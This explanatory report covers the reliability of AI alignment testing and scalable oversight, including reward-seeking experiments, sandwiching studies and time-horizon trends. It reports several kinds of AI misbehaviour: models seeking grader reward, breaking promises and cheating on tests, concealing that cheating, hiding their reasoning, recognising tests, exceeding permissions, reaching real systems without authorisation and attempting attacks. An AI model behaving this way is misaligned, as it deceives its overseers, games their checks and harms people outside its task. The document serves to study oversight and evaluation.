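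Even a valid upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate may not be low enough. It allows up to 3,000 failures in a million tasks, and a single failure could be serious.

### When training teaches a model to please its grader

A model might do well on alignment tests because it has learned to do whatever a grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour causally depends on its beliefs about what the grader wants.

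Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour. If the grader rewards honesty, a model will tell the truth whether it is following its developers' intentions or seeking the reward. Researchers from Apollo and OpenAI therefore gave models the belief that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers intended.

They made two copies of the same model and trained each on a large set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used training rather than putting the claims in the model's instructions because a model might disbelieve instructions, or take them for a test and choose what it thought the testers wanted.

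Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often when it thinks the leadership prefers a finished task, while one that follows the grader should do so more often when it thinks the grader prefers that.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

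Later versions seem to have become more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to anything in the documents. Højmark and colleagues tested this with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 coding tests. When the documents described a disagreement between the grader and users or developers, later versions increasingly sided with the grader. When the disagreement was between two parties other than the grader, the effect stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between tests.

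The team also applied the method to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and to a version of it that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward. After learning that the grader preferred a behaviour, the original model shifted its conduct by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating model by 86. The researchers knew the second model had been trained to cheat, so its larger shift is some evidence that their method measures what it should.

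These findings don't show how common reward-seeking is in released models, which do receive safety training. But the researchers expect it to increase, because developers are using more reinforcement learning and because guessing what a grader wants works in many kinds of task.

Reward-seeking could weaken alignment tests even if a model has no secret plan. A reward-seeker scores well wherever it can guess what the grader will reward, so its score is weak evidence of how it will behave when the grader is poor or absent. The problem may also be hard to fix. If a test reveals misconduct and developers train against it, the model might learn only that graders penalise that behaviour in that setting.

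Reading the chain of thought would expose only some of these cases. On the team's tests for reward-seeking, the two o3 versions reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took the action that suited the grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they took that action without any such reasoning. The method can also fail when a model recognises the test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

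### When misbehaviour could do little harm

Testers also have to run their tests where a failure would not cause a disaster. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith builds his account of the alignment problem around this limit. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he calls a situation a "safe input" if the AI has no genuine option of going rogue successfully, and a "dangerous input" if it does. For instance, an AI that manages a simulated power grid faces a safe input, but one that manages a real grid may face a dangerous input if it could escape human control by shutting the grid down.

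Developers can learn from mistakes on safe inputs, but they can't directly test whether an AI would go rogue on a dangerous input, because a single failure might be the catastrophe they are trying to prevent. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental difficulty in controlling an AI's motivations.

Carlsmith divides the work into four steps. Developers would first make sure the AI follows instructions on safe inputs, which requires accurate ways of judging whether it does. They would then rule out that it is faking, or behaving well to mislead them about what it would do on dangerous inputs. Next, they would study how behaviour carries over between kinds of situation, until they had good reason to expect the AI to follow instructions on dangerous inputs too. Finally, they would make sure those instructions forbid going rogue.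 Carlsmith thinks the last step may be comparatively easy and the others very hard, and he does not present the list as a solution.

The first two steps can fail in the ways already described, when a grader misjudges the model or the model adapts to the test. The third step would be difficult even with a perfect grader and a model that never recognised a test, because the 0.3% limit applies only to situations like those in the 1,000 trials. If none of those trials gave the model a real chance of success, the limit provides no direct evidence about situations that do.

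UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research in its tests of three Claude models, but noted that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success. Such a model would have the same perfect record on safe inputs as a well-aligned one, so testing on those inputs could not distinguish the two.

Carlsmith proposes studying comparable changes among safe inputs. Researchers could train a model in one set of situations, test it in an unfamiliar set where misbehaviour is still harmless, and see whether it continues to follow instructions. If they can predict the results of many such tests, they have some basis for predicting how the model will behave on dangerous inputs. This argument is much stronger if the model isn't faking, since a model that hides its intentions could behave well in every test.

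In practice, testers can also be wrong about which inputs are safe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. These incidents were not the kind of catastrophe Carlsmith has in mind, but they show that a supposedly harmless test can affect people outside it, and that a model's belief that it is in a simulation may be false.

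### What testers can still learn

Hobbhahn told the Senate subcommittee that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than researchers can improve the tools to monitor or control them, and called the recent incidents "warning shots". *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that a model's speed-up of training code rose from 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. The testimony recommended independent tests throughout development, stronger monitoring and steps to keep models' reasoning open to inspection. Apollo offers a monitoring product, so it may benefit from such policies, but METR's account of the Hugging Face incident supports Hobbhahn's concern. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026), a comment published by the University of Oxford in September, also describes an urgent need for better ways to measure the safety of advanced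 AI.

However, a test that has become less reliable can still reveal serious faults. OpenAI caught GPT-5.6 Sol exceeding its permission in almost half of its trials. In UK AISI's 100 scenarios, every model except Opus 5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack on an outside target, and six of the eight went on to try to deliver it. The researchers found these faults in recent models using simulations that several of the models could partly see through.

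Recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its results were fabricated, and in 32% it attempted delivery, so it must have done both in at least 21%. It may have attacked because it thought the targets were fake, so this is weak evidence about what it would do to real people. But the attacks still went outside its instructions.

The main question is whether models suspect a test more often during tests than during real use. A study by Apollo and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, found that models distinguish tests from real use almost as well as people do but overestimate how often they are in a test, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models say they are in a simulation even in deployment. If a model is just as suspicious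 in real use, its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour there, but its good behaviour in real use might then depend on a mistaken belief that someone could correct.

Bad results are generally easier to interpret than good ones. A model that passes a test might be well aligned, but it might also have recognised the test or guessed what the grader wanted. A failure at least shows that the model will misbehave under some conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model said it was in a simulation. The July incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 made the same claim about a real person.

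Testers can overinterpret failures too. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an earlier UK AISI study that criticised many tests of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, because they relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. A single alarming transcript may reflect an odd prompt more than a lasting tendency. The replays and the o3 experiment are stronger evidence because the researchers changed one thing at a time and compared the results.

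Developers can also search records of what models have already done. After its own incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million internal transcripts, including training runs and many kinds of evaluation, for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. This process found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The result is reassuring about one kind of misconduct, but an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four. Because the reviewer was also a Claude model, it might accept the same justifications for misconduct as the models it was reviewing. Anthropic could estimate how much such a scan misses by planting known examples of misconduct among the transcripts.

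## Why test oversight methods before AI surpasses people?

Planting known misconduct in a set of transcripts is useful because somebody already knows which transcripts are bad. The argument for testing oversight methods early starts from the worry that people will lose this kind of knowledge as models improve. It has three premises:

1. Researchers can score an oversight method only by comparing its results with reference answers.
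2. Once models exceed the best human experts, reference answers run out in areas that have no formal checks.
3. A method that developers first use after that point has to work without correction.

If all three premises are true, developers should look for a method's faults while experts can still recognise them and mistakes do little harm. Each is partly right, and people disagree most about the last.

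### What researchers can learn without reference answers

Researchers can detect some errors without knowing any right answers. Suppose an AI judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 questions, then on the same questions reworded, and contradicts itself on 60 of them. One verdict in each of those 60 pairs must be wrong, so the judge made at least 60 errors in 2,000 verdicts, or 3%. But it may have been wrong both times on the other 940 questions, so this check shows only that its error rate is between 3% and 97%.

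Researchers learn more from planted errors, because whoever planted an error knows where it is. But these tests only measure how well a method catches errors of that kind, and a model's own errors may be harder to see. To measure how often a method is right about a model's real output, researchers need reference answers for that output.

### When experts can no longer supply the answers

The forum essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives the loss of these answers as the main reason systems smarter than people are hard to oversee. If a person can read a transcript and see what went wrong, developers can fix the fault and check again. With a smarter system, the fault may be too subtle for anyone to catch. According to the essay, models had "not really" reached that point when it was written.

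Formal checks are one exception. People can rely on the proof of VP ≠ VNP because a program checked it, and a more capable model would not change that. People can also check some answers by waiting to see what happens. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, suggested in 2021 that developers could compare a stock-picking model with another model trained on how the shares performed over the following year. This is slow, and Cotra did not want to depend on it for training. A sufficiently capable system might also interfere with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure results.

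Researchers also won't lose reference answers in every area at once. A model may surpass every doctor at reading scans while still making legal mistakes that any good lawyer would notice. Experts who have a month can supply answers for a test in which the overseer has ten minutes. So researchers can keep testing a method in some areas after they can no longer test it in others. That helps only if the method's results in one area predict its results in another.

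### Cotra's case for practice

Cotra argued in 2021 that researchers should practise for the day when developers have to supervise models that are more capable than almost everyone at almost everything. In the meantime, they can work with models that are more capable than particular people at particular tasks. Cotra's example was GPT-3, which seemed to know more about health than strangers on a web forum but tended to give the kind of advice they might give. Cotra wanted researchers to find ways for overseers who knew less medicine than GPT-3 to get the best advice it could give. In one design, called sandwiching, non-experts supervise the model and experts only score the result.

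Cotra expected several benefits from testing oversight methods early. Researchers would learn practical details that they could not work out from theory, such as how to choose and train raters, how to word the questions and how to combine conflicting judgements. They would get more trustworthy AI assistants, which could help with later research. They might also discover that a promising method fails, or find one that works.

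Practice might also expose deception while it is still minor. Cotra thought it fairly likely that models would deceive people in small ways before any could do so with catastrophic results. Researchers already working with such models would then have time to study the problem before it became an emergency. Later events support the prediction about small deceptions. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide their cheating, and researchers have measured how one model's behaviour came to depend on what it thought its grader wanted. It is less clear whether researchers still have time to study such cases properly.

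### Objections to practising on current models

One of the objections Cotra answered is that future models may differ so much from current ones that practice teaches the wrong lessons. Cotra had no proof that this wouldn't happen, but wanted researchers to reduce the risk by working with large models, using methods that don't depend on knowledge of one subject, and giving reasons to think that the human effort would not grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger. A method that depends on a clever trick for checking French translations would not meet these criteria, even if it worked perfectly.

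A critic compared the problem to that of a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract and, knowing less than the lawyer, may not notice a bad clause. People have had this problem for centuries without finding a good general solution, and the critic argued that a few years of practice with AI may not produce one either. Cotra accepted that the work might need new ideas, but thought that attempting it would help people find them. Unlike the business owner, researchers can also run the same experiment hundreds of times and compare the results with answers they have hidden.

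Cotra argued that this kind of practice differs from ordinary product development. Companies already want useful models, but they would take easier routes to get them, such as building a bigger model, choosing tasks with simple measures of success, or hiring the best available experts as raters. Cotra's proposed research rules these out because it aims to learn how weaker overseers can manage. The distinction has held up reasonably well. Companies have since spent heavily on training with human feedback, but as of October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues had found no documented case of a leading laboratory using debate or similar protocols in production.

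The work might also speed up AI by making models more useful and attracting investment. Cotra estimated that in 2021 the world spent about a hundred times as much on AI as on alignment experiments of this kind. Each extra dollar spent on these experiments would therefore have to attract another hundred dollars to AI for both to grow by the same percentage. Cotra thought this unlikely, but conceded that impressive demonstrations can attract money, and became somewhat less enthusiastic about the proposal as a result.

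This reply assumes that a 1% gain for alignment research makes up for a 1% gain for AI in general, and a critic may reject that assumption. The history of RLHF also partly supports the objection. Labelers preferred Ouyang and colleagues' trained model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, so a method for making models follow human wishes can help a developer as much as a huge increase in scale.

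The most serious objection is that a model might behave well only until it can act freely. Such a model could cooperate with every experiment, and the method under test would appear to work. Cotra called this a weakness of the proposal, but argued that no other practical line of research was clearly better at dealing with it, and that smaller deceptions might at least show researchers what to look for. Cotra also expected much of the danger to come from more ordinary failures, such as training on ratings that reward the wrong thing. Early testing is therefore much better supported as a way to find out whether overseers can recognise bad work than as a way to find out what a model would do with real power.

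### Correcting methods after deployment

More optimistic researchers disagree that a method must work without correction. Engineers learn from bridges that fall, and AI developers have already learned from many alignment failures that did limited damage. Deep learning also lets developers try a technique on small models and then on a series of larger ones, so they can repair it if it gradually gets worse. On this view, developers need not get everything right before models surpass people, provided that each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last.

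There is good evidence that such correction happens. OpenAI and UK AISI both built new tests after the July incidents. OpenAI's next model did much better on OpenAI's test, though perhaps partly because the model recognised the test.

But each of these corrections began with a failure that somebody noticed. A computer break-in leaves victims and unusual network traffic. Bad advice about a hospital merger may leave no such signs, because patients could do worse for many reasons and nobody will see how they would have done under another plan. The case for early testing is therefore strongest for failures that overseers cannot see, since gradual correction works best when failures are visible.

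Fixing an oversight method also takes time. A developer has to notice the failure, find its cause, repair the method and check the repair, and newer models enter use in the meantime. Early testing lets the developer make some of the repairs before anyone depends on the method.

### Where models have overtaken experts

As of late 2026, models have overtaken experts mainly in areas where a program can check the answer. In mathematics, they have proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. In software, the usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It was about an hour in March 2025.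 They also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured something closer to scientific judgement. It gave models eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data or modelling human preferences. The model under test proposed experiments and drew conclusions, while a second model wrote and ran the code so that programming skill would not decide the outcome. The experiments could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an AI chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

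They scored each model by its compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would take about 17 hours to reach a result that took the best expert the full 40. Each attempt also cost about a thirtieth as much. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months, while the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

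Each problem in the study came with hidden test data, and a program could score a solution in minutes however the model had found it, so these results do not mean that AI research has run out of reference answers. The advantage depended partly on such scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, an earlier model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. The best experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was meaningful. They measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that, while the model rarely repeated a run. The study did not measure the ability to choose a problem worth solving.

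People still seem to be ahead on tasks that only people can judge. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

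*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found a similar gap in AI safety research. Experienced researchers rated research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals for which they had reported strong confidence in their scores. Human researchers pick the higher-scored proposal in a pair an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Claude Fable 5 and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on the concrete approaches.

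Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that AI progress has sped up on three measures. These mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results as rewards. Progress on other work may not have accelerated as much.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to test oversight methods now, because expert judgement is still a useful reference where nothing else is available. But tests such as TASTE cannot show when that stops being true. They score a model by its agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it was right and they were wrong, and might score much like a model with worse judgement. IdeaTaste has the same limitation, since an excellent idea that no scientist had in 2026 would count as a miss. Researchers could therefore pass the point where their answers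 stop being a reliable standard without the scores showing it.

### How far models move during one research project

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Over t months, task length then grows by a factor of

2^(t / 3.6)

A year contains 3.3 doublings, which makes a factor of about ten. The table starts from the 27-hour horizon and assumes 40-hour working weeks.

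| Time to develop and test a method | Growth in task length | Task length when the method is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times | 86 hours, or two weeks of work |
| 12 months | 10 times | 270 hours, or seven weeks |
| 18 months | 32 times | 860 hours, or five months |
| 24 months | 100 times | 2,700 hours, or 16 months |

So a team that spends a year developing a method to check a few days' work would finish when models could do seven-week projects. If checking time grew in proportion, a three-hour review would take thirty hours. A team that waited for those models before starting would be even further behind when it finished.

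The growth rate is fairly reliable as a description of METR's data. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. That would put annual growth at a factor of 8 to 13. The horizons themselves are less certain. One plausible kind of error would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress.

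The pace is hard to judge from one model to the next, as forecasts show. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March this seemed much too low, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). But in November METR reported 27 hours on a different set of tasks, which is close to the original prediction.

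Equal increases in task length do not always mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Above half an hour, each tenfold increase in length adds a similar amount of difficulty, but nobody knows whether this holds for projects of several weeks. Longer tasks are also not always harder to check. A program that takes seven weeks to write may consist of many parts that a reviewer can test one by one.

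AI's performance on ordinary work may also lag far behind its performance on the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times what OpenAI observes and 41 times what Google observes. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 amounts to about 18 months of progress, and Naam finds that the gap is widening. People may therefore have much longer to prepare to oversee AI on messy, everyday work than on tidy programming tasks.

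Other evidence suggests that they may have less time. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI's contribution to research. Outsiders cannot check this properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

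If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, models' horizons would grow a hundredfold during a one-year project instead of tenfold. AI could also speed up oversight research, and if the project then took six months, horizons would again grow tenfold during it. But the results on research judgement suggest that oversight research may not speed up as much as the rest of AI research, since much of the work is deciding what a result means for future systems. Experiments with human judges are also limited by how quickly the judges can work.

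### Models that outside researchers cannot test

Developers also have stronger models than the public ones in these measurements. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

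One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety techniques would then stop working. This is close to the premise that a method may have to work without correction. Mills also reports that the internal models have not yet surpassed people in virtually every field. The account relies on unnamed sources and gives no test results, so it is weak evidence about how dangerous any particular model is, but stronger evidence that people who work with these models doubt their methods for overseeing them.

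OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model for more security work. Employees at both companies have discussed keeping future models internal, but the spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

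Internal use would still require oversight, and outside researchers would have even less time to prepare for it. If internal models were six months ahead of public ones, a method that took a year to develop on public models would have to work on tasks 32 times longer inside the company, rather than ten times longer. Mills gives no figure for the actual lead. Keeping models internal would protect the public from some failures, but it would make gradual correction harder because only the company's staff could notice when something went wrong.

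## What happens when non-experts oversee a model that knows more than they do?

Sandwiching lets researchers study this question while experts can still supply the answers. Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment based on it in 2022. In that experiment, people who consulted the model did much better than the model alone. In later experiments, with different questions and newer models, people have done little or no better than the model alone.

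### How sandwiching works

The name comes from the model's position between two groups of people. In Cotra's medical example, the model knows more about health than the non-experts, who try to get sound advice from it. It is less reliable than the doctors, whose only role is to score the result at the end.

The non-experts are not allowed to consult doctors or read medical literature. Otherwise they could copy the answers from a textbook, which won't be possible for questions that only a superhuman model can answer. They may try almost any other method. For example, they could ask the same question in many different ways and accept an answer only if the model gives it every time and supports it with reasonable evidence. They could also train the model on the answers they accept.

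The work runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try a technique, look at the model's answers, and adjust until they are convinced that the advice is good. The doctors then compare this advice with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers use the doctors' verdict to improve the technique, and the inner loop starts again. By the end, the researchers should know whether any technique of this kind works and, if none does, how often they fail and how much harm the failures would do.

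The aim is a technique that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, before experts give them any feedback. Developers who supervise a model that surpasses every expert will have only the inner loop, with no experts to evaluate the results.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who is very pessimistic about alignment in general, restated the problem as trying to build a system that doesn't fool easily fooled people, while people who are harder to fool check the result. He added that the researchers must not try too many times or use too capable a system.

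Repeated attempts are a problem because a useless technique can pass by luck. If each of 20 useless techniques has a 5% chance of passing the experts' check, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A very capable system might fool the experts as well, or behave well because it expects them to check.

### Making people less able than the model

Researchers can create the ability gap by recruiting people who lack the relevant knowledge. Cotra suggested having people who can't program train a model to write code, or people who barely know French train one to translate it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software planning. A user who can't fully specify what they want, or reliably check the result, supervises a model that writes a requirements document. The measure of success is how close the result comes to what expert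 supervision would achieve.

Researchers can also limit the time or information given to overseers who could otherwise do the task. For example, they might give a model a whole scientific paper and its overseers only the abstract, then have people who have read the whole paper score the answers. Reference answers are easy to get in this design because any careful reader can supply them. Researchers can instead use weaker models as the overseers, though the test then won't show how human biases affect oversight.

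However, limiting readers' time is a poor way to simulate a lack of knowledge. A hurried reader can understand the sentence that settles a question once a model points to it, but a person who knows no medicine may read the decisive paragraph of a medical study and still not see why it matters.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues tested a gap in knowledge with MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. They tested a gap in time with QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. A story normally takes 15–30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question. Researchers have since used QuALITY to test debate.

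The participants used a chat window to question a 52-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF. The experiment checked their answers against known answers instead of having experts judge them. Because the participants couldn't retrain the model, the experiment tested whether they could get right answers out of an unreliable model, which is easier than making the model reliable.

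Ten people took part, five on each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it, choosing from four options and stating their confidence. The researchers then excluded one person from each task for doing too well without the assistant. One scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, both higher than the model's best result.

| | MMLU | QuALITY with five minutes |
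|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Group vote, no model | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Group vote with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model got its best results when it reasoned through each question 20 times and a reward model picked the best attempt. When the researchers simply asked it for an answer, it scored 57.2% and 59.2%. The "experts" on QuALITY were teams of ordinary readers with no time limit.

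The gap between the model's best result and the experts is the room that an oversight method has for improvement. The share of it that the group vote closed is

(group vote with model − best model) / (experts − best model)

This gives 12.4 / 24.4, or about 51%, for MMLU and 19.1 / 26.6, or about 72%, for QuALITY. Without the vote, a person working with the model closed only about 40% of the gap on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY, so much of the gain on QuALITY came from combining several people's answers.

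On the stories, participants said they asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, then looked for it in the text. On the exam questions, they learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic. Some asked about each option separately and reset the conversation in between, so that an earlier mistake couldn't influence the model's later answers. The larger share on QuALITY is consistent with participants lacking time on the stories and knowledge on the exam, since anyone can check a quotation, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

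### Why the result was weaker than it looked

On MMLU, individual participants were clearly less able than the model, but four of them voting without any help scored 66.0%, about the same as the model's best result.

The researchers showed participants the correct answer after each question to encourage them to experiment. This feedback seems to have taught participants little about the subjects, since their accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But they could learn from it which ways of questioning the model worked. An overseer of a superhuman model would not have such feedback when deciding whether a method was good enough to rely on.

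The group was also badly overconfident. The researchers combined votes by multiplying the probabilities participants gave each answer and choosing the answer with the highest product, so one very confident person could outweigh several hesitant ones. For example, if three people give A a 60% chance and a fourth is 99% sure of B, B wins.

The vote assigned 99% confidence to its answers on 84 of the MMLU questions and 89 of the QuALITY questions. If that confidence had been accurate, about one answer in each set would have been wrong, but about 16 were wrong on MMLU (81% right) and 11 on QuALITY (88% right). Some participants had accepted false claims because they sounded plausible and were hard to check. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use, but presented the experiment as evidence that researchers could study the problem with existing models.

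### Did careful questioning help?

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the 2022 transcripts in *Confirmation bias*. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. The same pattern appeared in a second set of data from the original team, but not on QuALITY. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations, so this doesn't mean that questioning the model did harm. But the pattern also fits a simple strategy of answering if you know and otherwise accepting the model's answer.

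A rough calculation shows how well that strategy could do. A person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57%, as unaided people did on MMLU. Suppose this person takes the model's word on the remaining 57% of questions, and the model gets 57% of those right, as it did when simply asked. The total is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75

This is almost exactly what people scored with the model. The calculation is generous, because it assumes that people know what they know and that the model does no worse on the questions they find hard than on the others. Still, people could have reached the MMLU result without spotting any flaws in the model's reasoning. For QuALITY the same calculation gives 72%, a few points below the actual 76.8%, so checking quotations may have helped there.

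### Two studies that found no advantage

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions that most participants would know little about. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right 75% of the time. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

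In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. For each one, they gave their own estimate, questioned GPT-3.5 (an older OpenAI model) without looking anything up, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answer.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them found the right answer. For 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. Another 40 had caught the model in a contradiction or worked out the answer from its replies. So some people did oversee the model successfully. But the overall score implies that participants also gave wrong answers to about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right, so they added more errors than they removed.

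The second study gave people far better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they gave an estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Participants scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, and neither group did better than the model. The list may have been too poor to help, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to be useful.

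After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Suppose a wrong answer about contract law cites three rules, two of them correctly. Someone who looks up those two finds that the model was right about both and becomes more confident in a false conclusion. Partway through, the researchers introduced a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not remove the effect.

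Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, but the results suggest that reading the model's answer first may have moved people's scores closer to the model's, raising the lowest and lowering the highest.

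This matters outside experiments because overseers will often know or be able to guess what a model claims. Someone judging whether a model is honest about its own goals will probably expect it to claim that it is, and may already think it is highly competent. Recchia and colleagues warn that such expectations could bias evaluators before they use any oversight method.

The researchers also tried to use good oversight to improve the model, a step the 2022 experiment left out. They had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning it on 72 new questions. The best imitation raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, probably because a long exchange made the model reconsider its first answer. Training a newer model, GPT-4o, on the research records of the two best performers brought no improvement.

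### Why a more accurate model changes the result

An overseer can correct a model's errors but can also reject its right answers. Let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the overseer spoils. The overseer then changes accuracy by

(1 − a) × c − a × s

In the first 2025 study, participants corrected about 38% of the model's wrong answers (c) and changed about 18% of its right answers to wrong ones (s). For a model that is right 75% of the time, these rates lower accuracy by 4 percentage points. At the same rates, participants would have raised the accuracy of a 60% accurate model by 4 points and lowered that of a 90% accurate model by 12, because a more accurate model has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

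People would probably defer more to a better model, which would reduce both s and c. An overseer who always defers never spoils a right answer or corrects a wrong one, so they will match the accuracy of any model. But their judgments are useless as rewards, because training would reward the model for whatever it already says. A useful overseer must be able to tell the model's errors from its right answers, and a good overall score doesn't show that ability.

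Part of the advantage in 2022 probably came from facts that participants knew and the model didn't. A model that has learned those facts no longer makes the errors that people could most easily correct. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The 2022 and 2025 experiments used different questions, participants and models, and neither team varied only the model's accuracy.

### Experiments with newer models

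Two larger experiments from 2026 measured how often people are right when a model is wrong. The first, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people without specialist training on questions covering specialist knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. In the main test, a majority vote among the people was right on 49.9% of the questions, and the model on 68.9%.

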